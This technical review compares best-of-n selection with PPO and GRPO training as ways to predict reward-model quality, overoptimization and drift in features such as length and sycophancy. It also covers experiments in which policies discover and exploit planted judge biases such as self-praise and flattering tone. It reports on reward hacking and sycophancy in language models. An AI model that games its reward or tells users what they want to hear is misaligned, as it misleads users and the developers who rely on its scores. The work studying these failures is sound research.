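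Length is part of the problem. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the GPT-4 solutions were much longer, so a reward model could score well by favoring short answers. One small reward model from the OpenAssistant project ordered 95.1% of these pairs correctly. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, which made them longer, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 20.2%. This model also had the worst γ of the 14 models.

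Audits that drew wrong solutions from many different models did much better. The design that agreed most closely with γ used three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, and gave the judge credit only if every correct solution outscored every wrong one. A gentler rule for the same six solutions gave credit for each of the nine correct–wrong pairs that the judge ordered correctly. For the MetaMATH policy, the results were:

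| Measure of the judge | r² with γ | r² with PPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Average over nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| γ itself | – | 0.75 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in how the optimizers use the reward. A single badly overrated response can spoil the result under best-of-n, as it can under the all-or-nothing rule. PPO learns from all the responses, so it depends more on a stable signal than on a strict ranking. They also warn that γ depends on the optimizer and its settings, so an audit tuned to match γ may be valid only for those settings.

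The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because with ten judges, one or two unusual runs could produce the difference between 0.74 and 0.83. The nine-pair audit, which involved no optimization, predicted PPO accuracy at least as well as γ did. With the MetaMATH policy, the audit's r² was 0.83 and γ's was 0.75. With the Llama policy, both were about 0.82. These results give a developer little reason to prefer a best-of-n probe over a well-designed audit if the only goal is to know which judge will give the more accurate policy after a short PPO run.

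### When the best-of-n ranking fails

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which best-of-n ranked reward models in the wrong order. In the benchmark, a judge has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The team then ran PPO with 17 reward models.

The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had learned from example answers but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks used to evaluate PPO. Best-of-16 used the same policy but a somewhat different set of tasks, so its scores are only comparable with each other. The rows below come from the full results:

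| Model the judge was built from | Judge's training data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
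| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Tulu and Skywork are two collections of preference comparisons. The PPO prompts came from Tulu, so they differed from the prompts used to train a reward model on Skywork data alone.

The three judges built from Llama 8B Instruct ranked in the top three under best-of-16. PPO with the top-ranked judge raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points, from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with a judge that scored 48.0 under best-of-16, more than eight points lower, raised it by 6.1 points. A developer who chose the judge by best-of-16 would have picked one of the worst of the 17 for PPO.

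The pattern is less clear for the judges trained only on Skywork data. They did well on the benchmark, but their best-of-16 scores of 50.0 and 49.2 were lower than those of most judges trained on Tulu data. These low scores were a partial warning, but best-of-n still ranked both judges above the one that scored 48.0, which did better in PPO.

Best-of-n identified very bad reward models. Three of the 17 were trained on deliberately flipped labels, and the two worst of these came last in both best-of-16 and PPO. Among the other 14, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO scores was about −0.5. Nine of those 14 came from the policy's own model family and were trained on data that included the Tulu prompts. Their PPO scores all fell between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was hardly any difference for a ranking to predict.

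Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should not use a high-scoring reward model directly, but should apply its training recipe to a model from their own policy's family. They found the same gap when they repeated the runs with the mismatched reward models under a weaker KL penalty. But model family isn't the only factor. In Kim and colleagues' runs with the Llama policy, the reward model that gave the highest accuracy after PPO was built on InternLM, and it beat three built on Llama.

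### Two judges with the same ranking

Best-of-n and PPO can disagree partly because best-of-n uses only the order of the judge's scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n. Such a judge always picks the best of the n responses, and no selection method can do better.

PPO and GRPO belong to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which also use the sizes of the differences between scores. Two invented judges show why this matters. Both score responses from 0 to 1 and put them in the same correct order:

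| Response | Share of the policy's responses | Wide judge | Narrow judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct but unclear | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | almost none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Best-of-n picks the same response from any batch with either judge, so the two judges have identical gold curves and the same γ. But a basic policy gradient step changes the log-weight of a response in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The average score is 0.60 with the wide judge and 0.98 with the narrow one, so the push towards the clear, correct response is ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.133 with the wide judge and ⅓ × 0.02 = 0.007 with the narrow one. Learning starts 20 times more slowly with the narrow judge because nearly all of its scale covers gibberish that the policy never writes.

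The reward variance, meaning the variance of the judge's scores over responses sampled from the policy, is 0.107 for the wide judge and 0.00027 for the narrow one. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the gold score and the proxy score, however accurate the judge is.

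GRPO would cancel the difference in this example, since it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. The clear, correct response would get an advantage of about 1.2 from either judge. But real scores contain errors, and if the narrow judge's scores are off by 0.02 at random, the division magnifies those errors along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the pattern of their results.

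Their main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. A strong reward model provided the gold score. The team compared five learned reward models, which were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own responses, with an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores. With all scores on a common scale, the artificial model had a reward variance of 0.11, while the others had between 0.31 and 0.63. The gold score rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones.

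Across these six judges, the gain in gold score after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial judge, which Razin and colleagues built to separate the two properties. An average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

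A best-of-n probe could also measure reward variance. The probe already has the judge score many responses to each prompt, so the developer can calculate the variance from the same batch with almost no extra computation. Two judges with similar gold curves but very different variances may behave differently in PPO.

Reward variance might also explain the failure of the Llama-based judges in RewardBench 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the same judge can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best judge depends on the policy. But nobody has shown that this happened in the Tulu runs. Comparing the spread of each judge's scores on the Tulu policy's responses would test it.

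### A weak policy is not always an exploiting one

A policy can end up with a poor gold score because it exploited the reward model or because it learned very little. Razin and colleagues observed both. With the perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were compressed, the proxy and gold scores both rose slowly. With RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model with high variance and low accuracy, the proxy score rose more than with any other reward model, but the gold score did not rise to match. Only this second run has the growing proxy–gold gap that a probe for exploitation should predict.

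A developer whose policy learns too slowly can train it for longer or use a reward model whose scores are more spread out, but if the policy is exploiting the reward model, longer training makes the exploitation worse. A reward model that speeds up learning can also make exploitation start sooner. In the first passes through the data, some learned reward models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself did. In longer runs, the gold score leveled off sooner with the learned reward models, and it could then fall.

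Most of the evidence on rankings concerns policy quality rather than exploitation. Kim and colleagues compared judges by accuracy after short PPO runs with a KL penalty, which leaves little room for overoptimization. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so a policy that reached 60 and then collapsed would have the same entry in their table as one that stayed at 60. A final score alone also can't show whether the Llama-based judge that gained only 0.4 points was exploited from the start or barely moved the policy.

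A best-of-n ranking can therefore help a developer avoid a useless reward model, but it doesn't show whether a long training run will exploit a useful one. Testing for exploitation requires tracking the proxy and gold scores throughout training.

### Ensembles that passed the best-of-n test

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did follow both scores in an earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the OpenAI setup with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In half of their experiments, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

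They trained five proxies instead of one, using the same data but different random seeds, and combined their scores. They compared a plain average with two conservative rules. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus a multiple of the variance between the scores, so disagreement lowers the reward.

For example, suppose an exploit works on only one of the five reward models, and its scores are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0. An honest response gets 2.3 from all five. The exploit scores higher under the plain average, at 2.76 to 2.3. The honest response scores higher under the lowest-score rule, at 2.3 to 1.8, and under the uncertainty-weighted rule, at 2.3 to about 1.4 when the multiple is 0.5. Neither conservative rule helps if all five reward models make the same mistake, which is a real possibility when they share training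 data and a starting model.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, and saw no overoptimization with either conservative rule, with or without the flipped labels. The plain average did overoptimize with the flipped labels.

The ensembles were less effective against overoptimization under PPO than under best-of-n. Over 3,000 PPO steps without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

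A developer with only the best-of-n results would have concluded that a conservative ensemble was enough, and might have removed the KL penalty to let the policy learn faster. The PPO run would then have overoptimized, even though the probe had shown no overoptimization with 12,500 samples per prompt. The best-of-n results did correctly show that the conservative rules were safer than a single reward model, and that the plain average was risky under noisy labels. In PPO with those labels, the plain average did best with a KL penalty of 0.1, ten times the value that suited the conservative rules.

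## Which features drift under selection and under training

Proxy and gold curves like those of Coste and colleagues show when a judge's score stops tracking quality, but not how the policy's outputs changed to raise that score. Feature drift gives some indication of those changes. Under light optimization, a short formula predicts the drift using only samples from the starting policy.

### Measuring drift in a probe

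The developer can measure drift under selection from the same batch of responses used for the best-of-n curve. The developer computes the feature for every response and puts these values into the subset formula from *WebGPT* in place of the gold scores. For length, this gives the average number of tokens in the selected response at every n up to the batch size. The drift at each n is that average minus the average at n = 1. In a reinforcement learning probe, the developer samples responses to the same prompts from the starting policy and from each early checkpoint, then subtracts the starting policy's average feature value from each checkpoint's.

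Length is easy to count, and a small probe measures it well. If the lengths of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 80 tokens, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 tokens. Flattery is harder to measure because a person or another language model has to label each response, and the labels contain errors.

### What the covariance predicts

The drift under best-of-n follows from the same factor as its KL distance, $n u^{n-1}$ for a response of rank $u$. The average of a feature $g$ among the kept responses is the starting policy's average of $g$ times this factor. Since the factor itself averages one, the change in $g$ is a covariance:

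$$\text{drift}(n) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; n u^{n-1}\big).$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this formula and a similar one for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal result of such training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the judge's score and $\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens. For small $\beta$, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, which gives

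$$\text{drift} \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r).$$

Under light optimization, a feature moves in proportion to its covariance with the judge's score. Best-of-2 follows the same rule with the rank $u$ in place of the score. The developer has to compute the covariance among responses to the same prompt and then average over prompts. Pooling responses across prompts would mix in differences between prompts. For example, if coding questions get both long answers and high scores, length and score will be correlated in the pooled data even if length doesn't affect the judge's score within each question.

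If the feature and the score are also jointly normal, the formula gives a drift in tokens. Let $\rho$ be their correlation and $\sigma_g$ the feature's standard deviation. A response that scores $z$ standard deviations above average then has, on average, a feature value $\rho\sigma_g z$ above average. Best-of-n keeps a response whose expected $z$ is $m_n$, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, so

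$$\text{drift}(n) = \rho\,\sigma_g\,m_n.$$

If length has a standard deviation of 80 tokens and a correlation of 0.4 with score, the responses kept at n = 16 ($m_n$ = 1.77) are about 57 tokens longer than the starting policy's average. The difference is 33 tokens at n = 4, 75 at n = 64 and 104 at n = 1,000.

In the normal case, best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning both add 32 tokens for each standard deviation by which they raise the judge's score. A developer can therefore plot length against proxy score in the best-of-n probe and look for the same slope early in the PPO run. PPO can raise the score much further, though. A rise of four standard deviations would add 128 tokens, and best-of-n would need about 20,000 samples per prompt to achieve it.

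### Where the prediction breaks

The normal formula works worst for rare features. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the covariance with the score is $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the share of responses that have the feature and $\Delta$ is the difference in average score between responses with and without it. A small $p$ makes the covariance tiny even when $\Delta$ is large.

Suppose scores are normally distributed, and a certain phrase appears in every response in the top thousandth and in no others. Best-of-1,000 then returns the phrase whenever any of the 1,000 responses contains it, which happens 63% of the time. Using the covariance between the phrase and the score, the normal formula predicts that the phrase's share will rise by only 1.1 percentage points. If the phrase is too rare to appear in the developer's batch, its measured covariance is zero.

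Drift can also reverse direction as n grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which responses that agree with a user's mistake all score 1, while most responses that correct it score 0 and a few score much higher. If half of all responses agree and 5% of the corrections score 5, agreement has the higher average score, and its share rises from 50% to 85% at n = 4. But larger batches are more likely to include a high-scoring correction, so agreement falls to 67% at n = 16 and 20% at n = 64. The exact covariance formula for best-of-n gives all of these values correctly, while a forecast from average scores predicts the wrong direction at n = 64. The opposite reversal would occur if flattering responses were the ones that rarely scored very high.

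A related failure occurs when a feature's effect on reward changes outside the starting policy's usual range. For example, a judge may reward each extra token between 200 and 400, where nearly all of the starting policy's responses lie, but penalize length beyond 600. Samples from the starting policy would not reveal the penalty. Recomputing the covariance on samples from each checkpoint would show the change, but only once the policy had begun to write responses longer than 600 tokens.

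Some drift comes from the training loss rather than the judge. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on problems that it consistently failed, so every response earned the same reward, −0.5. Responses grew longer even though a constant reward has zero covariance with length. The paper links this growth to PPO's loss, which averages over the tokens of a response, so spreading a fixed penalty over more tokens makes the average smaller.

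GRPO has a length bias too. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the standard version gives longer responses weaker updates, which favors short responses among the successes and long ones among the failures. Best-of-n has no loss function, so it would show neither effect. A short control run with the judge's scores shuffled among the responses to each prompt would help separate the optimizer's contribution from the judge's.

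### Sycophancy under both optimizers

An early comparison of drift under the two optimizers comes from the AI company Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They used the learned reward model that had served as the judge for Claude 2, an assistant of that year, and tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

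- Feedback sycophancy: the model comments more favorably on a text when the user claims to like it than when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy: the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy: the model repeats a user's mistake, here the attribution of a famous poem to the wrong poet.

For best-of-n, they drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and let the judge choose among 1 to 32 of them. For reinforcement learning, they measured checkpoints from Claude 2's own training. They also measured checkpoints from an older 52-billion-parameter model, trained against a different judge. Their text gives directions, not amounts:

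| Kind of sycophancy | Best-of-n, Claude 2 judge | RL, Claude 2 judge | RL, older judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |
| Answer | Fell | No stated rise | Rose |

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes the rise in feedback sycophancy under best-of-n and builds on the experiment.

A best-of-32 probe would have forecast feedback sycophancy correctly but mimicry incorrectly. The error is hard to attribute to the optimizer alone, because the best-of-n experiment used a different starting policy and Claude 2's training used its own mix of prompts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a judge's effect depends on details of the optimization, and leave the interaction between the two to later work.

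"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" offers a reason why one judge can push different kinds of sycophancy in different directions. The study used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from human preference data for 23 features, then fitted a model to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also preferred truthful responses. Which feature drifts therefore depends on what else the high-scoring responses have in common.

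As a control, Sharma and colleagues also scored the same kind of batch with a second version of the judge, in which an explicit request for truthful answers preceded each conversation. The original judge consistently selected more sycophantic responses than this version, even for the kinds of sycophancy that fell as n grew. Comparing its selections only with the starting policy would have hidden this bias.

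A feature can also remain very common even as selection reduces it. In another test, the policy was instructed to agree with users' misconceptions. Selection with the Claude 2 judge reduced the sycophancy, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of responses were still sycophantic at n = 4,096. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open model families after each stage of training. The models were about as sycophantic after learning from example answers as at the end of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't test a probe's forecast. But it does mean a developer who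 finds no drift may still have a very sycophantic policy.

Papadatos and Freedman provide a better-matched comparison of the two optimizers. Starling-LM is a public model trained from OpenChat-3.5 by reinforcement learning against the reward model Starling-RM. Papadatos and Freedman ran best-of-n on OpenChat-3.5 with the same reward model, up to n = 32, and measured feedback sycophancy on 100 poems. Sycophancy clearly fell as n grew, yet Starling-LM was marginally more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. Each percentage has a standard error of up to five points, so reinforcement learning may not have changed sycophancy at all, but it did not produce the large drop that the best-of-n results predicted.

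Best-of-n on the same policy increased feedback sycophancy when it used a different judge, UltraRM. The direction of drift can therefore change with the judge, even for the same policy.

Few recent studies track length, formatting or flattery under both selection and training against the same judge. Shapira and colleagues come close. For each factual question with a user's mistaken belief attached, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they then ran best-of-n on a separate policy, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, as the covariance predicts.

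A public PPO checkpoint was also more sycophantic than its starting policy, but Shapira and colleagues do not show that it was trained with the judge they had measured, so this result doesn't confirm the forecast for PPO. The scores may reflect style as well as agreement, because the two sets of responses came from different instructions and the comparison did not control for length.

Most recent evidence on length comes from reinforcement learning alone, and it shows responses growing longer in some cases and shorter in others. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes training a company's in-house model with GRPO against a judge that favored long responses. The policy learned to pose extra questions to itself and answer them. The developers added a length penalty and made the KL penalty ten times as strong. Without the stronger KL penalty, quality stagnated while the reward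 rose. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a policy trained with a simple version of GRPO to reduce sycophancy collapsed towards very short responses until the researchers set a minimum length.

### How soon a policy finds a planted bias

A natural judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a given drift. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting the bias themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, a language model grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checks for one target pattern and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the pattern is found. The score without the bonus serves as the gold score. When two of the researchers graded a sample by hand, their scores differed from the gold score by 0.095 on average, on a scale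 from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one per run: particular words or stock phrases (lexical), warm or reassuring closings (tone), praise for the response itself (self-praise), and a rigid three-part structure (format). The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which they trained with GRPO on general instructions (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). Both judges used a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family as the policy.

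Onset required an average gap between the two scores of at least 0.08 to 0.12 and the pattern in at least 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring responses. The reported onset is the most common result across 12 combinations of these thresholds. The gap consists entirely of the bonus, so the first condition is met when at least 16% to 24% of responses earn it, depending on the threshold. Onset therefore shows that the pattern has become common, not that quality has fallen.

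| Task | Bias | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Final task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |

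Training without a planted bias gave final scores of 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, the instruction-following test used for the VerInstruct runs. The policy never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think both patterns were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time.

They distinguish discoverability, which they measure by the onset, from exploitability, which is how fast use of the pattern grows afterwards. They say discoverability depends on how often the pattern accompanies good work, which they measure with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the pattern is more common in responses that do the task well than in poor ones. Within each task, the biases with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets.

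Further runs with other bonus sizes weaken this result, which came from six runs. Wang and colleagues' figures for the two biases they retested don't support their claim that the relationship holds for every bonus they tried. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet the policy found the lexical bias much sooner, at step 133 instead of 316. The odds ratios also predicted the wrong order with a bonus of 1.0. These comparisons are between different tasks, so something other than the odds ratio may have determined how quickly the policy found each bias.

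The covariance formula suggests that frequency matters too. If a share $p$ of responses contain the pattern, and these score $\delta$ higher than the rest before the bonus, then

$$\mathrm{Cov} = p(1-p)(\delta + 0.5).$$

A pattern that appears in 20% of responses and lowers the gold score by 0.1 has a covariance of 0.064, compared with 0.012 for a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and raises the score by 0.1. The more common pattern therefore gets more than five times the initial push, even though it hurts quality. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure accounts for this difference in frequency, while the odds ratio does not.

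Once a policy finds a bias, how heavily it uses it seems to depend on a different property, how easily the policy can write the pattern. In five of the six runs, use of the pattern grew by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, and the exception was the format bias. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to write each pattern, it succeeded in 100% of attempts for lexical, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. They conclude that a pattern the policy struggles to write spreads slowly even after discovery. A single difficult pattern is weak evidence, but the test is easy to run and a developer could add it to any probe.

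The size of the bonus mostly affected when a bias started. On HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the lexical bias start at step 70 instead of step 133. On VerInstruct, the format pattern took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses, regardless of the bonus size. This may be partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

Self-praise had the latest onset and the lowest final score on both tasks, so early discovery did not mean greater harm. A short probe on HealthBench would probably have missed self-praise, which lowered the policy's score from 42.8 at the start to 36.1. It would have detected the tone and lexical biases, but the policies with those biases finished slightly above 42.8.

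### Longer answers may be better answers

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft reasoning model, describes a GRPO run in which response length correlated strongly with accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's AIME performance improved by more than 10% in 90 steps. Its developers wanted the longer responses because the model was learning to work for longer before answering. A developer who treated length drift as exploitation would have stopped a successful run. In the same project, however, responses far longer than the median were typically wrong, so greater length could indicate better work in one range and failure in another.

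Drift towards the vocabulary a judge rewards is just as ambiguous until someone checks the work separately from the judge's score. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a prompt optimizer filled rationales with its judge's keywords and raised the share that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Better rationales could have produced the same rise in the judge's score and the same shift in wording, and only the unchanged precision ruled that out.

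If a best-of-n batch has gold scores, a developer can test directly whether a feature such as length goes with better responses. The developer keeps the longest of every 16 responses, instead of the one the judge prefers, and checks its gold score. If the gold score rises with length, some of the 57 extra tokens in the earlier example may be worth having. If it stays flat or falls, longer responses are no better on average, and the judge's preference for them is a likely target for the policy. The result applies only to lengths that the starting policy already produces, so the developer has to repeat the test on later checkpoints as responses grow.

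## Where best-of-n falls short of a long training run

Best-of-n samples only from the starting policy, and selection makes any one response at most n times as likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit because it updates the policy and then samples from the updated policy. A response that earns a high reward at one step becomes more likely at the next, so training has more chances to reinforce it.

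KL distance from the starting policy gives a rough comparison between best-of-n and a long training run. If the run ends at 20 nats, best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples per prompt to go as far, according to the formula for its KL distance.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* treats this as a practical limit. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so best-of-n could in principle find any exploit. But if the starting policy writes an exploit once in a trillion responses, no realistic n will find it. Training may still reach it through intermediate versions. For example, a policy that first learns to add one sentence of self-praise could later write whole paragraphs of it, which the starting policy almost never did.

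### An exploit in one response out of 100,000

Suppose one in 100,000 of the starting policy's responses contains an exploit, and the judge gives it the top score. Best-of-1,000 returns the exploit whenever at least one of the 1,000 samples contains it, which happens about 1% of the time. A probe on 1,000 prompts therefore selects about ten responses with the exploit. These lower the share of correct answers by at most one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.6 points if half the answers are correct. The drop is too small to see in the gold curve, although a developer who reads the top-scoring responses may notice the exploit.

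For the training run, take 100 steps with 768 responses each. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this batch size for most of their mathematics experiments. The run produces 76,800 responses, and if the policy kept its original habits, the chance of at least one exploit would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{76{,}800} \approx 0.54.$$

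The probe generated a million responses, so it was more likely than the training run to produce the exploit. But the exploit stays at 1% of the probe's selected responses, while a single appearance during training can change the policy.

If GRPO draws 16 responses to a prompt and the judge accepts only the exploit, the exploit gets an advantage of 3.75. The update raises the probability of each token in the exploit, and these increases multiply. If the exploit is a 20-token phrase and each token becomes 5% more likely, the phrase becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

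At first, the policy writes the exploit in about one of every 100,000 responses, or once every 130 steps. If the rate rises to one in 1,000, the exploit appears in about half of the steps and its growth speeds up. Seventeen doublings of the odds take it from the starting rate to 57% of responses. The first ten bring it only to 1%, so most of the doublings happen while the exploit is still hard to see.

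Even a long training run may not reinforce the exploit. If the judge accepts the exploit only half the time, the chance of a rewarded exploit in 76,800 responses falls from 54% to 32%. If the judge also accepts the honest responses to the same prompt, the exploit gets little or no advantage. A single update may also be too small to make the exploit noticeably more likely, or later updates may undo it.

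A longer run is nearly certain to produce an exploit at least once. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues lasted 7,400 steps. Even at 768 responses per step, fewer than it actually used, that would be 5.7 million responses. If the policy never changed and one response in 100,000 was an exploit, about 57 of them would be exploits.

### Rare strategies in trained language models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that training makes rare behavior more common, though it concerns correct solutions rather than reward model exploits. They used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on BoxNet, a task outside the training data that the starting policy rarely solved. Training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts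 from 34% to 51%. The trained policy therefore solved problems that 1,024 samples from the starting policy had missed.

They also compared the strategies in 16 responses from each policy to each of 240 questions. About 13% of the trained policy's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting policy's 16 responses to the same question. For one programming problem, the starting policy compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 responses, while the trained policy used binary search in 11 of 16. Sixteen responses are too few to show how rare binary search was before training, since a strategy used in 10% of the starting policy's responses would be absent from a sample of 16 about a fifth of the time.

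Cheng and colleagues also prove a result about coverage, the share of prompts that a policy solves at least once in N attempts. In their simplified model, the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out perfectly. Suppose N = 1,000 and, on at least a tenth of prompts, the starting policy picks a working strategy at most once in 4,000 attempts. If training raises that rate above 0.37% on at least 97.5% of prompts, coverage rises by more than 2.5 percentage points. The proof doesn't require the strategies to be honest, so it also applies to exploits if "working" means that the judge accepts the result.

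Training can also make rare strategies disappear. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Most commonly across the tests, especially in mathematics, the success rate in one attempt rose but coverage in 1,024 attempts fell. A best-of-n probe could therefore find a rare exploit that the target run would have suppressed.

The same theory suggests that a policy trained with a very weak KL penalty keeps the strategies that earn reward on the most training prompts, counting similar prompts more heavily. These strategies stay in their original proportions, so an honest method that works on every prompt would keep its lead over a rare exploit. But if each honest method works on only some prompts and the judge accepts the exploit on every prompt, the exploit can replace the honest methods. A probe on easy prompts could miss this danger.

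### An RL run as a number of samples

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, from November 2026, measures a conversion rate between reinforcement learning and best-of-n for image generators. The rate is the smallest n at which best-of-n with the original model gives a correct image as often as the trained model does with a single image.

The main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators. The training reward came from GenEval, which automatically checks whether an image shows the requested objects, counts, colors and positions. An image counted as correct if two other automatic judges both accepted it. On 398 new prompts, a single image from the original model was correct 41.2% of the time, and a single image from the trained model was correct 68.0% of the time.

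The equivalent n depends heavily on what selects the image. A perfect picker finds a correct image whenever the batch contains one.

| Original model | Training | What selects the image | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | Perfect picker | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | DiffusionNFT, five rewards | Perfect picker | 5.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | Perfect picker | 6.4 |
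| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-GRPO, text-reading reward | The training reward | 5.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | The training reward | Above 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | A vision-language model | Above 32 |

A developer's probe most resembles the two rows in which the training reward selects the image. For prompts that ask for written text in the image, the reward reliably detects the text, and choosing the best of about six samples matches the trained model. The GenEval reward could score only prompts with objects it could recognize. On those prompts, best-of-16 reached 43.2%, while one image from the trained model reached 54.6%, and 32 samples did not close the gap. The number of samples needed to match the same kind of training can therefore range from about six to more than 32, depending on the reward.

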